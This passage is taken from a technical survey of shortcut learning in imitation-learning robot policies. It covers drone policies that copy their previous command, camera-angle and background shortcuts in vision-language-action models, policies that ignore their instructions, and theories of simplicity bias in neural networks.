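The imitator tended to earn the smallest share of the expert's reward in the tasks where it was most predictable relative to the expert, but six tasks are too few to establish a firm relationship. Individual runs were more informative. In Walker2d, a two-legged robot fell because it kept repeating the action that held its right knee straight when the knee should have bent. Some HalfCheetah imitators never moved from their resting position, much like Codevilla's cars that stayed stopped at traffic lights.

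Those motionless robots are perfectly predictable whatever the reason they stand still, so a high score on the measure doesn't prove that a policy is using its previous action. Testing this requires changing the policy's inputs and checking whether its output changes too.

### The drone that repeated its last command

*Aero-VPA* (Lee, November 2026) describes a policy that flies a quadrotor drone through simulated forests. The policy receives a camera image with depth, the direction and distance of the next waypoint, and 13 numbers describing the drone's state. Four of those numbers are the last command sent to the flight controller: a velocity in three dimensions and a rate of turn. The expert, a planning program that had access to every tree's position, supplied about 5.5 million frames of flight.

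On 5,000 held-out frames of expert flight, the policy's velocity command differed from the expert's by a median of only 0.02 m/s. The policy then flew 60 missions and completed none. It crashed in 51.7% and ran out of time in the rest.

To find out why, Lee took a frame of expert flight, replaced one input with the same input from a different frame, and measured how much the policy's command changed. For scale, the expert's commands in two different frames typically differ by 1.13 m/s. Swapping either the camera image or the waypoint changed the policy's command by 0.01 m/s. Swapping the previous command changed it by 0.85 m/s, and the new output was within 0.31 m/s of the expert's command in the frame that supplied the swapped value.

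The policy's commands therefore depended very little on the trees or its destination. This added very little to its training error, because each of the expert's commands was usually within about 0.02 m/s of the one before.

Lee then trained a policy without the last command as an input. Its held-out error was still 0.04 m/s, but it also failed all 60 missions, mostly by flying into the ground. It copied the drone's measured velocity instead, which also records the previous action because it follows the last command after a short delay. Swapping the velocity changed the policy's output by 1.17 m/s, while swapping the image changed it by 0.03 m/s.

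### What DAgger changed

Lee next tried DAgger, a training method that runs the learner, has the expert label the states the learner reached with the correct actions, and retrains the learner on those labels. In each round, the drone flew 201 missions in the training forests. The planning program, acting as the expert, labelled every state and took control when the flight became unsafe.

After one round, the drone completed 38 of 180 test missions without help, or 21.1%. It completed 12 of the 60 missions that the original policy had also flown, all of which the original policy had failed. A second round lowered the completion rate to 12.8%. After a third round, Lee trained four more policies, each with a different measure against copying, and they completed between 11.1% and 15.6% of their missions.

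The table gives the median change in the command, in m/s, when Lee swapped each input on frames of expert flight. A dash means that the policy didn't receive the input or that Lee gave no figure.

| Policy | Last command | Measured velocity | Image | Waypoint | Missions completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned, all inputs | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 of 60 |
| Cloned, no last command | – | 1.17 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0 of 60 |
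| DAgger, one round | 0.96 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 38 of 180 |
| DAgger, two rounds | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 23 of 180 |
| DAgger, three rounds, no last command | – | 1.10 | – | – | 20 of 180 |
| DAgger, three rounds, neither | – | – | 0.43 | 0.42 | 24 of 180 |

DAgger produced the first successful flights, but the policy still copied its previous action on expert frames. It responded more to the image in states it had reached by itself, where swapping the image changed the first DAgger policy's command by a median of 0.17 m/s, and by at least 1.41 m/s in a tenth of cases. The policy had learned to respond to the trees in some of those states.

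Its command in those states was still wrong by a median of 0.49 m/s, and in 24.2% of frames it pointed more than 45 degrees away from the expert's.

Two of the four measures after the third round kept all the inputs. In one, Lee hid the velocity and the last command in half of the training frames. In the other, Lee gave more weight to frames in which the command changed. Both policies still followed the last command closely, and each completed 28 missions.

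The policy without either input did use the image and the waypoint, but it no longer predicted the expert well. Its held-out error rose to 0.31 m/s, and it completed only 13.3% of its missions. It still received some information about the last command through a component that predicts the next camera view.

This policy had largely stopped copying its previous action and flew no better, so copying can't be the whole reason for the drone's failures. The narrow camera view is another likely cause. In the states that the first DAgger policy reached, the expert's answer pointed outside the camera's view, or towards a spot with no valid depth reading, in 34% of frames, compared with 3.7% in the expert's own flights. The expert had information about the whole forest, so some of its answers depended on trees that the drone could not see.

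The largest improvement came from a safety layer with no learned parts, which raised the first DAgger policy's success rate from 21.1% to 52.2%. The layer remembers obstacles for 15 seconds and overrides dangerous commands. It works around the copying because each corrected command becomes the "last command" in the policy's next input. When the drone has stalled, the layer also nudges it towards the waypoint so that the policy has some movement to repeat.

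Lee trained each version only once and tested them all in simulation, so the small differences between the DAgger policies may not mean much. The swap test doesn't depend on those differences, and it is the most direct evidence that an imitator can literally copy its previous action.

### Policies that use the past too little

*Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (Torne, Tang and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite problem in a study of robot arms. It compared two kinds of policy that received the last 16 observations. A regression policy predicts a single action directly. A diffusion policy refines random noise step by step into a sequence of actions, which lets it represent several ways of doing the same task.

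Torne and colleagues used a version of the predictability test. They trained a small network to predict each action from the one before it, and calculated

predictability ratio = (error on the expert's actions) / (error on the policy's actions).

A ratio above 1 means the policy's actions are more predictable than the expert's, as a copycat's would be. The Hopper figures above give a ratio of about 8, although that test used nine previous actions instead of one. On three simulated tasks, the regression policies again scored above 1. The diffusion policies scored roughly 0.01 to 0.1, so their actions were much less predictable from the previous action than the expert's were.

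Torne and colleagues concluded that diffusion policies make too little use of past actions, and trained them to predict the actions they had already taken as well as future ones, a method called past-token prediction. This brought the ratio close to the expert's. On four real-robot tasks that require memory, such as moving exactly two scoops of material, policies trained this way averaged a 70% success rate. Policies that saw almost no history averaged 15%, and policies with history but without past-token prediction scored near zero on three of the four tasks.

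Torne and colleagues improved their policies by making them keep more information about the previous action. This contrasts with earlier remedies such as the adversarial training in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, which removes surplus information about that action from the network.

The low ratio is weaker evidence than the improvement in success because, like the earlier version of the test, it measures behaviour and not which inputs the policy uses. An arm that fumbles and jerks is unpredictable whichever inputs its policy uses. A diffusion policy that starts from fresh noise each time may also be unpredictable because it switches between two good plans.

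Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, question how general the problem is. They trained nearly 200 diffusion policies and found that longer histories often did no harm when there were enough demonstrations and the network was suitable. The type of network Torne and colleagues used did badly in these tests, which could explain why their ordinary long-history policies failed so completely.

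Past-token prediction was not enough either. Agarwal and colleagues trained all their ordinary long-history policies to predict past actions, yet some still got worse as the history grew. Part of the benefit of Torne's recipe seemed to come from another step, which trains the image-processing part of the network on short histories and then freezes it. Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) found in *BPP*, a paper on robot tasks that need memory, that this freezing made their policies considerably worse, so its effect seems to depend on the task or the network.

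In one of the failures, a simulated manipulation task with 50 demonstrations, Agarwal and colleagues saw the same pattern as in Pong. Longer histories lowered both the held-out loss and the success rate. They attribute this to overfitting and to the unfamiliar situations that a policy's own actions create. The result comes from a single training run, and they note that nobody has rigorously established how far causal confusion applies to diffusion policies.

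### When should we expect copying?

Lee's drone policy shows that diffusion-style training doesn't prevent copying. It used flow matching, a close relative of diffusion that also turns random noise into a sequence of actions, and it copied its previous action almost perfectly. But the drone received its last command as an explicit input, while the robot arms had to infer their past actions from images and joint readings.

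How far ahead a policy must predict may also matter. Sobol Mark and colleagues trained robots to enter a password on a set of buttons, using policies that predicted either 10 or 50 actions at a time. They tested how well a simple classifier could infer how many buttons had been pressed from each policy's internal features. When they moved from expert recordings to the robot's own attempts, the classifier's error grew 7.2-fold for the policy that predicted 10 actions and 2.9-fold for the one that predicted 50.

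The policy that predicted 50 actions also succeeded more often, even when the robot carried out only the first 10 before looking again, so the benefit came from learning to predict further ahead. This is likely because repeating the last action predicts the next action well but the fiftieth poorly. The drone's policy also predicted 16 commands at a time, but these covered only 0.32 seconds of flight, in which the right velocity would usually change very little.

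Copying is therefore most likely when a policy can easily read its last action and that action stays nearly correct for as long as the policy has to predict. Many driving and flying systems meet both conditions, especially if they choose a new action many times a second. Copying is not the default outcome of imitation learning, though, even when the policy has access to a history.

Torne's finding also weakens the usual diagnosis of causal confusion. De Haan and colleagues took worse performance with more information as the telltale sign, but a policy that makes too little use of its past actions can also get worse when given a longer history. Sobol Mark and colleagues add that long histories contain misleading patterns other than past actions. The driving figures from Wang and colleagues fit any of these explanations, and telling them apart would require a swap test like Lee's.

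## Do robot policies also rely on backgrounds and camera angles?

A copycat policy relies on traces of its own earlier actions. Other imitators fail because they rely on cues that don't come from any action, such as camera position or background colour. These failures look much more like that of the classifier that responds to grass.

### The spoon and the can

Xing and colleagues tested three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot episodes pooled from many datasets. They ran the tests in a simulator that reproduces the settings of two of those datasets, Bridge and RT-1. When told to put a spoon on a towel, a Bridge task, all three policies instead picked up a Coke can, a task found only in RT-1.

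A collection this large contains too many possible cues to show which one caused the error, so the group ran a small experiment with a real robot arm. They started with π0, a vision-language-action model already trained on large robot datasets, and fine-tuned it on two tasks. In 20 demonstrations filmed from the left, the arm put a tissue bag on a plate, and in 20 filmed from the right, it put a snack bag there. Both bags were always on the table, so the model could tell the tasks apart from either the instruction or the camera angle alone.

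Xing and colleagues then swapped the angles. People watched videos of the trials and gave each a score of 1 if the robot clearly went for the bag that matched the camera angle, 0.5 if its behaviour was ambiguous, and 0 if it tried to follow the instruction, even if it failed. The average score was 0.6, and the robot completed the instructed task in only 20% of trials.

The experimenters chose the camera angle, and the arm's actions could not change it. Imitation learning can therefore produce an ordinary visual shortcut without feedback from the policy's own errors.

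### How separate datasets create the correlation

Robotics labs usually record a few tasks in one place with fixed cameras. In a pool of such datasets, the look of the scene indicates which dataset an episode came from, and so which tasks are likely. In the part of Open X-Embodiment that Xing and colleagues analysed, only 165 of 182,158 task instructions appeared in more than one dataset.

Their model uses the relevant factors u and irrelevant factors v from their definition of a shortcut. In this example, u is the instruction and v is the camera angle. Suppose a collection consists of two equally large sub-datasets that share no instructions or camera angles, and that u and v are independent within each.

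The entropy H(u) is the average number of bits needed to identify the instruction. One bit identifies the sub-dataset, and the rest identify the instruction within it, so

H(u) = 1 + [H(u₁) + H(u₂)]/2,

where u₁ and u₂ are the instructions in the two sub-datasets. The same reasoning gives H(v) = 1 + [H(v₁) + H(v₂)]/2.

The mutual information I(u,v) is the number of bits that the camera angle provides about the instruction. The angle reveals the sub-dataset, which is worth one bit, but nothing about which of that sub-dataset's instructions applies. So I(u,v) = 1. Xing and colleagues divide this by the average of the two entropies to get a number between 0 and 1:

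normalised mutual information = 2I(u,v)/[H(u) + H(v)] = 2/(2 + C/2) = 4/(C + 4),

where C = H(u₁) + H(u₂) + H(v₁) + H(v₂).

If each sub-dataset has one instruction and one angle, then C = 0 and the result is 1, so the angle identifies the instruction perfectly. If each has eight equally likely instructions and eight equally likely angles, all four entropies are 3 bits, C = 12, and the result is 4/16 = 0.25.

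In the second case, the camera angle still provides one bit, but that only narrows sixteen instructions down to eight, so the policy must get the other three bits from somewhere else. More variety within each sub-dataset therefore makes the correlation less useful without removing it.

Sharing instructions or camera angles between sub-datasets can weaken the correlation between instruction and angle. Xing and colleagues give an upper bound for this case, but it doesn't always hold. Suppose two sub-datasets contain the same two instructions and the same two angles, and that instruction and angle are independent within each. In the first, 90% of episodes have instruction A and 90% have the left camera. In the second, both figures are 10%. The bound is zero, but the normalised mutual information is about 0.32. Overlap weakens the correlation most when the sub-datasets also have similar proportions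 of each instruction and angle.

### Breaking the correlation

Xing and colleagues tested these ideas in LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. The arm had to put a bowl on a plate, and the tasks differed in where the bowl started. The policies were trained on one group of starting positions seen from one range of camera angles, and on a second group seen from another range. At test time, the researchers swapped the angles. The scene had only one bowl, so a policy that used the camera angle to decide where to reach went to a spot with no bowl.

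The group tested π0, a smaller vision-language-action model called MiniVLA, and a diffusion policy that received no instructions. In the least varied conditions, all three failed every swapped trial. They began to succeed when the group widened the range of angles within each sub-dataset or moved the two ranges closer together. Adding more bowl positions helped the two models that received instructions but not the diffusion policy.

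More variety in camera angles can also make a policy perform worse. When the number of angles rose from two to ten but each task had its own angle, MiniVLA's success on swapped trials fell to zero. The formula gives a normalised mutual information of 0.46 when ten tasks are split evenly between two fixed angles, and 1 when each task has its own angle, because the angle then identifies the task completely.

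On the real robot, the best remedy was to add a third task, putting paper in a basket, and film it from both sides. This would lower the normalised mutual information from 1 to 0.4 if every filmed combination of task and side had the same number of demonstrations. The shortcut score fell from 0.6 to 0, and the success rate rose from 20% to 75%.

When new recordings are too expensive, software can alter the old ones. Xing and colleagues used an image generator to redraw each frame from the other camera's position, which lowered the shortcut score to 0.15 and raised success to 55%. In another experiment, a banana and a watermelon each had their own camera angle and background. Digitally swapping the fruits between scenes reduced the score from 0.8 to 0.25. But *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* warns that too much synthetic video can outweigh the real demonstrations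 and make training unstable.

### The same data, different models

Whether a policy takes the shortcut depends on the model as well as the data. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata et al., 2026) repeated the LIBERO viewpoint test with more models. When the two camera angles were furthest apart, π0 took the shortcut in 99% of swapped trials, while SmolVLA, a much smaller model, never did.

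They also checked whether the error was present before the robot moved. They took the first frame of each training recording, paired it with the other task's instruction, and examined the network's internal representation of the action it was about to take. Let d_task be the distance from this representation to the usual one for the instructed task, d_cue the distance to the usual one for the task that matches the camera angle, and D the distance between those two. Then

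action margin = (d_task − d_cue)/D,

which is positive when the network leans towards the task suggested by the angle.

Across 21 combinations of model and camera separation, ranking the policies by this margin gave nearly the same order as ranking them by shortcut rate (rank correlation 0.83). The first frame of an expert's recording shows no effects of the policy's actions, so this correlation is good evidence that the shortcut doesn't depend on feedback.

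Gerigk and colleagues also blocked information from the image or the instruction at different layers of the network. In the early layers, the image pushed the action towards the wrong task. In SmolVLA, later layers used the instruction to correct this, but the correction was weak or absent in models that relied on the shortcut.

Their remedy, task scrubbing, adds a small classifier that predicts the task from the image features. Training adjusts the image-processing part of the network to make the classifier fail, so the visual signs of the task keep changing and the instruction becomes a more reliable indicator of the task. The table gives percentages before and after scrubbing.

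| Model | Shortcuts, swapped angles | Success, swapped angles | Success, training angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0 → 0 | 10 → 73 | 62 → 74 |
| SmolVLA with an older backbone | 45 → 0 | 4 → 64 | 37 → 66 |
| MiniVLA | 100 → 0 | 0 → 26 | 50 → 44 |
| π0 | 99 → 0 | 0 → 48 | 70 → 69 |
| π0.5, a successor to π0 | 100 → 28 | 0 → 28 | 66 → 45 |

The π0.5 average combines two training runs in which scrubbing worked with a third in which the policy still took the shortcut about 90% of the time. Gerigk and colleagues also chose the strength of scrubbing for each model partly by its success on swapped trials, which an engineer could not do for an unforeseen shortcut. They tested only two tasks.

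*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with a different method, which trains a policy to predict features of the near future that stay the same when the camera or background changes. In the paper's version of the swapped-angle test, the shortcut score fell from 0.73 to 0.05, and the success rate rose from zero to 58%.

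### When a drop in success is not a shortcut

Before scrubbing, SmolVLA never went for the wrong location but still succeeded in only 10% of swapped trials. It apparently identified the right task but couldn't carry it out from an unfamiliar angle. A drop in success after a visual change is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut unless someone also checks what the robot did instead.

This matters for benchmarks that change the scene and count successes. Kim, Kim and colleagues report that OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 95.3% to 10.4% when the camera moved, but only to 93.6% when the background changed. The older OpenVLA fell from 76.5% to 0.8% with the camera change and to 34.8% with the background change. Moving the camera changes how each point in the image corresponds to a movement of the arm, whereas changing the background leaves the target in the same place in the image. A policy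 could therefore fail after the camera moves because it misjudges where to move the arm, even if it never used the old angle to guess its task.

Clutter can also reduce a robot policy's success. In *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models*, Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) added three to five irrelevant objects to simulated scenes. On a coffee-making task, the success rate of the π0.5 model fell from 90% to 58%. Training the model to focus its attention on the robot and the relevant objects raised its success rate in cluttered scenes to 85%. The researchers attribute the original drop to shortcut learning, but the added objects were absent from training, so they may simply have distracted the policy.

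### The book under another book

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes a task in which a robot arm removes a book from a shelf, pulling it out horizontally if nothing is on top of it and vertically if another book is. The demonstrations contained equal numbers of both motions, but the horizontal pull appeared more often against a white background and the vertical pull more often against another colour.

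Agia tested a diffusion policy against the white background, and it succeeded in 44% of 25 trials. The policy often pulled the book horizontally even when a second book lay on top, and the second book fell.

*CUPID* (2025) introduced a remedy that removes some of the demonstrations. The method scores each of the policy's own attempts as 1 for success or −1 for failure, then estimates how much each demonstration contributed to the actions in those attempts. Demonstrations that mostly encouraged failed attempts get low scores, and the engineer discards them. In the bookshelf task, these were the horizontal pulls against a white background. After retraining on the remaining data, the policy succeeded in 84% of trials.

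A rival method used a classifier to distinguish the situations in successful attempts from those in failed ones. It wrongly attributed the failures to the stacked book, which was present when the robot failed but was what the robot should have responded to.

The background stayed white in all of these trials, so they don't directly measure what happens when the colour changes. Still, the gain after removing one combination of colour and motion and the kind of mistake the policy made are both good evidence that it used the colour. The book fell because of the robot's error, but the wall was white before the robot moved.

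### Reading the score in Pong

*Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2021) describes a less clear-cut case in the video game Pong. An imitator trained on ordinary screens played poorly whether or not the researchers covered the score. An imitator trained with the score covered played well on both kinds of screen. The first imitator had evidently come to depend on the score, which a player doesn't need to return the ball.

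One possible reason is that the training data came from only 20 games. A particular score, such as 14–6, occurs in few of them and could help the network recognise a moment it has seen before.

The score is a visual cue like the white wall, because it is visible in a single frame and stays the same throughout a rally. But it results from past play, as the brake light results from past braking. When the imitator plays, its own play determines the score, and a weak imitator soon reaches scores that the expert rarely or never had. The score reflects the player's actions more slowly and less directly than the brake light reflects the driver's, since it changes only when someone wins a point and doesn't reveal the player's last action.

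To discourage the imitator from relying on any one object, Park, Seo and colleagues first trained a separate network to group similar parts of the screen, such as the paddles or the score digits. They then randomly hid whole groups while training the imitator. This raised the average Pong result from 3.7 to 12.5, on a scale from −21 to 21. Across 27 games, the mean score rose from 82.0% to 114.9%, where 0% is random play and 100% is a human player's score.

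Some of this gain probably had nothing to do with the score display. Dropout, a standard method that hides individual features at random, raised the Pong result to 10.0 without using any information about objects. The median across games also rose much less than the mean, from 46.7% to 53.6%.

### How often do robots ignore their instructions?

The policies that went for the wrong bag had ignored their instructions, a problem that several groups measured in 2026. *LangForce* (2026) trained a model without instructions. The scene alone was nearly always enough to identify the task, so the model still succeeded in 44.6% of trials across 24 simulated household tasks, compared with 47.8% for the same kind of model trained with instructions.

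A more direct test is to give a trained policy the wrong instruction and see whether it still completes the original task. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) calculates

language share = (success with correct instruction − success with wrong instruction)/(success with correct instruction).

For OpenVLA-OFT, the share was 100% on LIBERO-Goal, where ten tasks use the same scene, but only 2% on LIBERO-Object, where the task can be inferred from the objects on the table. *When Does Language Matter?* (2026) found the same difference when the instructions were translated from English to French. Success fell only from 98.4% to 97.6% on LIBERO-Object, but from 97.9% to 15.2% on LIBERO-Goal.

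LIBERO-Spatial falls between the two. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), which covers 21,350 episodes, reports that OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded on LIBERO-Spatial 61–64% of the time when its instructions were unreadable.

The problem is therefore common, but mainly where the scene predicts the task, as it does in many benchmarks. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) cites a finding that most LIBERO suites have one task per layout. Policies trained on these suites will carry out a default task even when the instruction is blank, so a score of 98% on such a benchmark is very weak evidence that a robot will follow instructions.

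The most direct remedy is to train on scenes that allow several tasks. *MESA* (2026) varies the objects and their positions so widely that π0.5 needs the instruction to pick the right task. When given a random instruction instead, the model succeeded only when it happened to attempt the right task.

*When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) proposes a way to correct an already trained model while the robot is running. The system predicts one action with the instruction and another without it, then exaggerates the difference between them. This made policies follow unusual instructions in familiar scenes more often. But making a policy rely more on the instruction is not always safe, since *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) reports the opposite failure, in which shortcuts based on the instruction override what the robot sees.

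On LIBERO-Object, the instruction identifies the task at least as well as the layout does, so accuracy on the training data can't explain why the policy relies on the layout instead. Xing and colleagues suggest that the scale of the differences matters, because images differ more between robot datasets than instructions do. In a simple linear model that starts with all its weights at zero, doubling the distance between two datasets along one input roughly doubles the first training update to that input's weight. If robot policies behaved the same way, the camera angle would influence them before the instruction did. However, real robot policies are far from linear, and SmolVLA followed the instruction after training on the same data as π0.

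## Does a preference for simple features explain both?

In the viewpoint tests, the camera angle and the instruction predicted the task equally well during training, yet π0 followed the angle. In Waterbirds, the bird predicted the label better than the scenery did, yet the classifier often relied on the scenery. Researchers usually attribute this to simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to settle on simple functions or easily extracted features. Wen and colleagues apply the same explanation to policies that copy their previous action. If they are right, causal confusion and image shortcuts have the same cause as well as the same definition.

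### Networks that use only the simplest feature

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested the idea with a precise measure of simplicity. Each artificial example is a list of numbers labelled with one of two classes, and each position in the list is a feature. They measure a feature's complexity by how many linear pieces a classifier needs to predict the class from it as well as possible. A linear feature is positive for one class and negative for the other, so one cut-off separates them. For a five-band feature, the classes alternate in five bands along the number line, so separating them takes four cut-offs.

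In one dataset, each example had one linear feature and 49 five-band features, and any of the 50 was enough to predict the class perfectly. Shuffling a feature's values between examples breaks its link to the class, which shows whether a trained network relied on it. Shuffling the linear feature reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while shuffling the other 49 together had no effect. This happened with fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks.

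The group found the same in images with a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them, GoogLeNet, could tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it could not use the digit.

In these tests the simple feature was as accurate as the complex ones, so relying on it did not reduce a network's accuracy on the training distribution. Shah and colleagues then added noise to the linear feature so that it predicted the class only 95% of the time, while each of the other features, now with seven bands, still predicted it perfectly. Fully connected networks still relied only on the linear feature. They scored 94–95% on new data but at least 98% on the training data, so they had evidently memorised many of the training examples for which the linear feature predicted the wrong class. The same networks reached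 100% on new data when the linear feature was absent.

### Predictivity and availability

Simplicity is only one reason a feature might be easy for a network to use. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity (how well it predicts the label on the training distribution) from its availability (how easily a given network extracts and uses it).

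Their artificial data have a core feature and a shortcut feature. Each tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other, and its predictivity is the probability that its sign matches the class. The group could multiply either feature by a larger factor before combining the two into a list of 100 numbers. This makes the feature more available without changing its predictivity.

Even an ideal classifier would make some use of a shortcut that adds information. Hermann and colleagues therefore define

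shortcut bias = (the model's reliance on the shortcut) − (an optimal classifier's reliance on it).

Linear models had almost no shortcut bias. Adding one hidden layer of nonlinear units produced a bias, and deeper networks had a stronger one. With enough amplification, the networks preferred the shortcut even when it was less predictive than the core feature, whose predictivity was 90%.

The group also used several approximations to derive a formula for wide networks with one hidden layer. Let a be a feature's amplification and let μ be the distance of each class's average from zero, which is larger for more predictive features. By this formula, the network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product aμ. If one feature is 90% predictive (μ = 1.28) and the other is 85% predictive (μ = 1.04), the network is more sensitive to the less predictive one when its amplification is more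 than about 1.24 times the other's.

In photographs, a large background may be more available than a small animal because it fills more of the image. When Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on pictures containing a coloured circle and a coloured square, it relied more on the larger shape even when the smaller one was more predictive. They also trained it on versions of Waterbirds that varied in how well the background predicted the label. As the background became more predictive, the network's accuracy on birds in the wrong habitat fell much further than an optimal classifier's would have. Shrinking the background or removing its colour reduced the problem.

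Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, tested which cue networks learn when several are equally predictive. They trained networks on images of simple objects in which colour, shape, size and orientation always varied together, so that every square might be large and red, for instance. They then used test images with new combinations to find which cue each network had learned.

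A fully connected network and a vision transformer classified by colour almost every time. A small ResNet also preferred colour but made some use of size, shape and orientation. The order of preference barely changed over ten training runs with different starting parameters. When colour no longer varied with the class, size took its place.

Scimeca and colleagues explain the order using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest description of a rule. Training is more likely to arrive at a rule with a short description because many more settings of a network's parameters produce such a rule than produce one with a long description.

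The swapped-angle tests on robots have the same design, but π0 and SmolVLA relied on different cues after training on the same data. Availability, unlike a fixed ranking of cues from simple to complex, can explain this difference because it depends on the network as well as the cue. That dependence on the network also makes it hard to predict before training which cue a robot policy will use.

### Why a perfect feature may not be enough

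A network may use a shortcut even when another feature is just as simple and predicts the label perfectly. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this with a linear model. Each example had 300 inputs. One always equaled the label, which was +1 or −1. Another, the shortcut, matched the label's sign in 90% of training examples and was ten times as large. The other 298 were random noise.

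The model classified all 1,000 training examples correctly. Its accuracy was below 40% on test data in which the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time, although using the perfect input alone would have given 100%.

Puli and colleagues trace this to the way the model trains. Cross-entropy loss keeps falling as a model becomes more confident, and gradient descent gradually moves a linear model towards the max-margin solution, which is the smallest set of weights that gives every training example a score of at least 1 in the right direction. The perfect input needs a weight of 1 to do this, but the shortcut needs only 0.1 because it is ten times as large. The shortcut gets about 100 of the 1,000 examples wrong, and the model corrects these by using the noise to recognise each one. Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin solution depends more on the shortcut than on the perfect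 input when the exceptions are few, the shortcut is large and there are enough noise inputs.

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, consider a model that receives only a feature that always predicts the label and the shortcut. If the training data contain even a few exceptions to the shortcut in each class, the max-margin solution ignores the shortcut, because any weight on it would lower the exceptions' scores. A network that can memorise the exceptions can still use the shortcut. The Waterbirds classifier seems to have memorised them, since it correctly labelled training birds on unusual backgrounds but often mislabelled new ones.

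An imitator could do the same by memorising the few frames in which the driver changes action and copying the previous action in all the rest. But this explanation probably applies only to some policies, and fits a driving policy with a few discrete actions better than one that outputs velocity commands for a drone. Squared error, the usual loss for continuous actions, penalises predictions that are too large as well as too small, so it pushes all the examples in a two-class task towards the same score. Puli and colleagues prove that if there are more examples than inputs, a linear model that gives every training example in their task the same score must rely on the perfect input alone.

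### What a network learns first

Wen and colleagues' explanation also covers continuous actions. They consider two functions that both fit the training data closely but differ widely outside the training range, where one of them, h, is linear in the inputs. They prove that, under certain conditions, at some point in training the network has a small training error and, outside the training range, is close to h and far from the other function. The proof builds on an earlier finding that networks behave like linear models early in training. It approximates the network with a neural tangent kernel, which works best for very wide networks.

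They illustrate this with a small regression, in which a two-layer network learned from 1,000 noisy points on the curve 1.5x⁵ + 2x, with x between 0 and 1. In this range the curve is hard to distinguish from 1.5x⁴ + 2x, because the two differ by at most about 0.12, roughly the size of the noise. At x = 2, however, they differ by 24.

The network received x and one extra input, which was either zero, x⁴ or x⁵. All three versions fitted the training range well. The table gives the root-mean-square distance between each network's predictions and the two curves for x between 1 and 2.

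| Extra input | Distance from the x⁵ curve | Distance from the x⁴ curve |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 18.13 | 8.84 |
| x⁴ | 9.06 | 0.26 |
| x⁵ | 0.24 | 9.08 |

The network that received x⁴ followed the x⁴ curve outside the training range, although all its labels came from the x⁵ curve. The extra input added no new information, because x⁴ can be calculated from x. It only made the x⁴ curve a linear function of the inputs, and therefore more available than the x⁵ curve.

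Copying is also a linear function when the previous action is one of the inputs, because the policy only has to give that input a weight of 1 and the others 0. Recognising a red light from pixels is a much more complicated function. The same reasoning could explain why Lee's drone policy followed its last command when it had both the command and the measured velocity as inputs, and switched to the velocity when the command was removed. But the last command also predicted the expert's actions slightly better, so the drone experiment, unlike the regression, doesn't separate availability from predictivity.

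The argument is weaker for a policy that has to recover its previous action from camera frames. Comparing two images to judge a car's speed isn't a linear operation, and the proposition gives no reason to expect a network to prefer it to reading a traffic light. The proposition also describes the network only at some point in training, so further training could in principle lead it to a different solution.

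What a network learns early can nevertheless be hard to undo. Park and colleagues trained a small convolutional network to name shapes covered in textures. When texture reliably indicated shape from the start of training, the network later named only 5.6% of shapes correctly if the texture indicated a different shape, compared with 81.2% when it had first trained on random textures.

Degrading the images did not have this effect. Park and colleagues tested simple classifiers on pictures of digits, using features from a range of fixed networks. Accuracy on images whose textures conflicted with the digits was 58.9% after training on textures that matched the digits only at chance level, and 3.8% after training on degraded images whose textures always matched.

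The group measures a cue's reliability by the information it gives about the label. For two equally common labels and a cue that is right with probability p, this is

I = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

If a driver's previous action matches the current one 99% of the time, it provides 0.92 of the one bit needed to choose between brake and throttle. An imitator gets this reliable cue from its first training example onwards, unless someone arranges the data differently. Park and colleagues' results suggest that a model has trouble learning other cues under these conditions, but they tested only image classifiers.

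### A thousand frames at traffic lights

All of these explanations apply only if a network relies on a cue more than the cue's accuracy justifies. Whether a copycat policy does this depends on how well it could have done without copying, as a constructed example can show.

Suppose a 1,000-frame recording shows an expert driving past a series of traffic lights, always braking on red and pressing the throttle on green. In 990 frames, the expert repeats the action from the frame before. In the other 10, the light has just changed, so the expert switches actions. The table compares two rules on this recording under three conditions.

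| Condition | Accuracy of obeying the light | Accuracy of copying | Reason to copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy reads the light perfectly | 100% | 99% | Only a bias |
| The policy misreads the light in 2% of frames | 98% | 99% | Copying is more accurate |
| The policy reads the light perfectly, but the recording omits the 10 conflict frames | 100% | 100% | A bias breaks the tie |

If the policy can read the light perfectly, obeying it is more accurate than copying. A policy that copies anyway must have some bias towards copying, such as those Shah and colleagues or Puli and colleagues describe. If the recording has no conflict frames, both rules fit the data equally well, as in Scimeca and colleagues' test.

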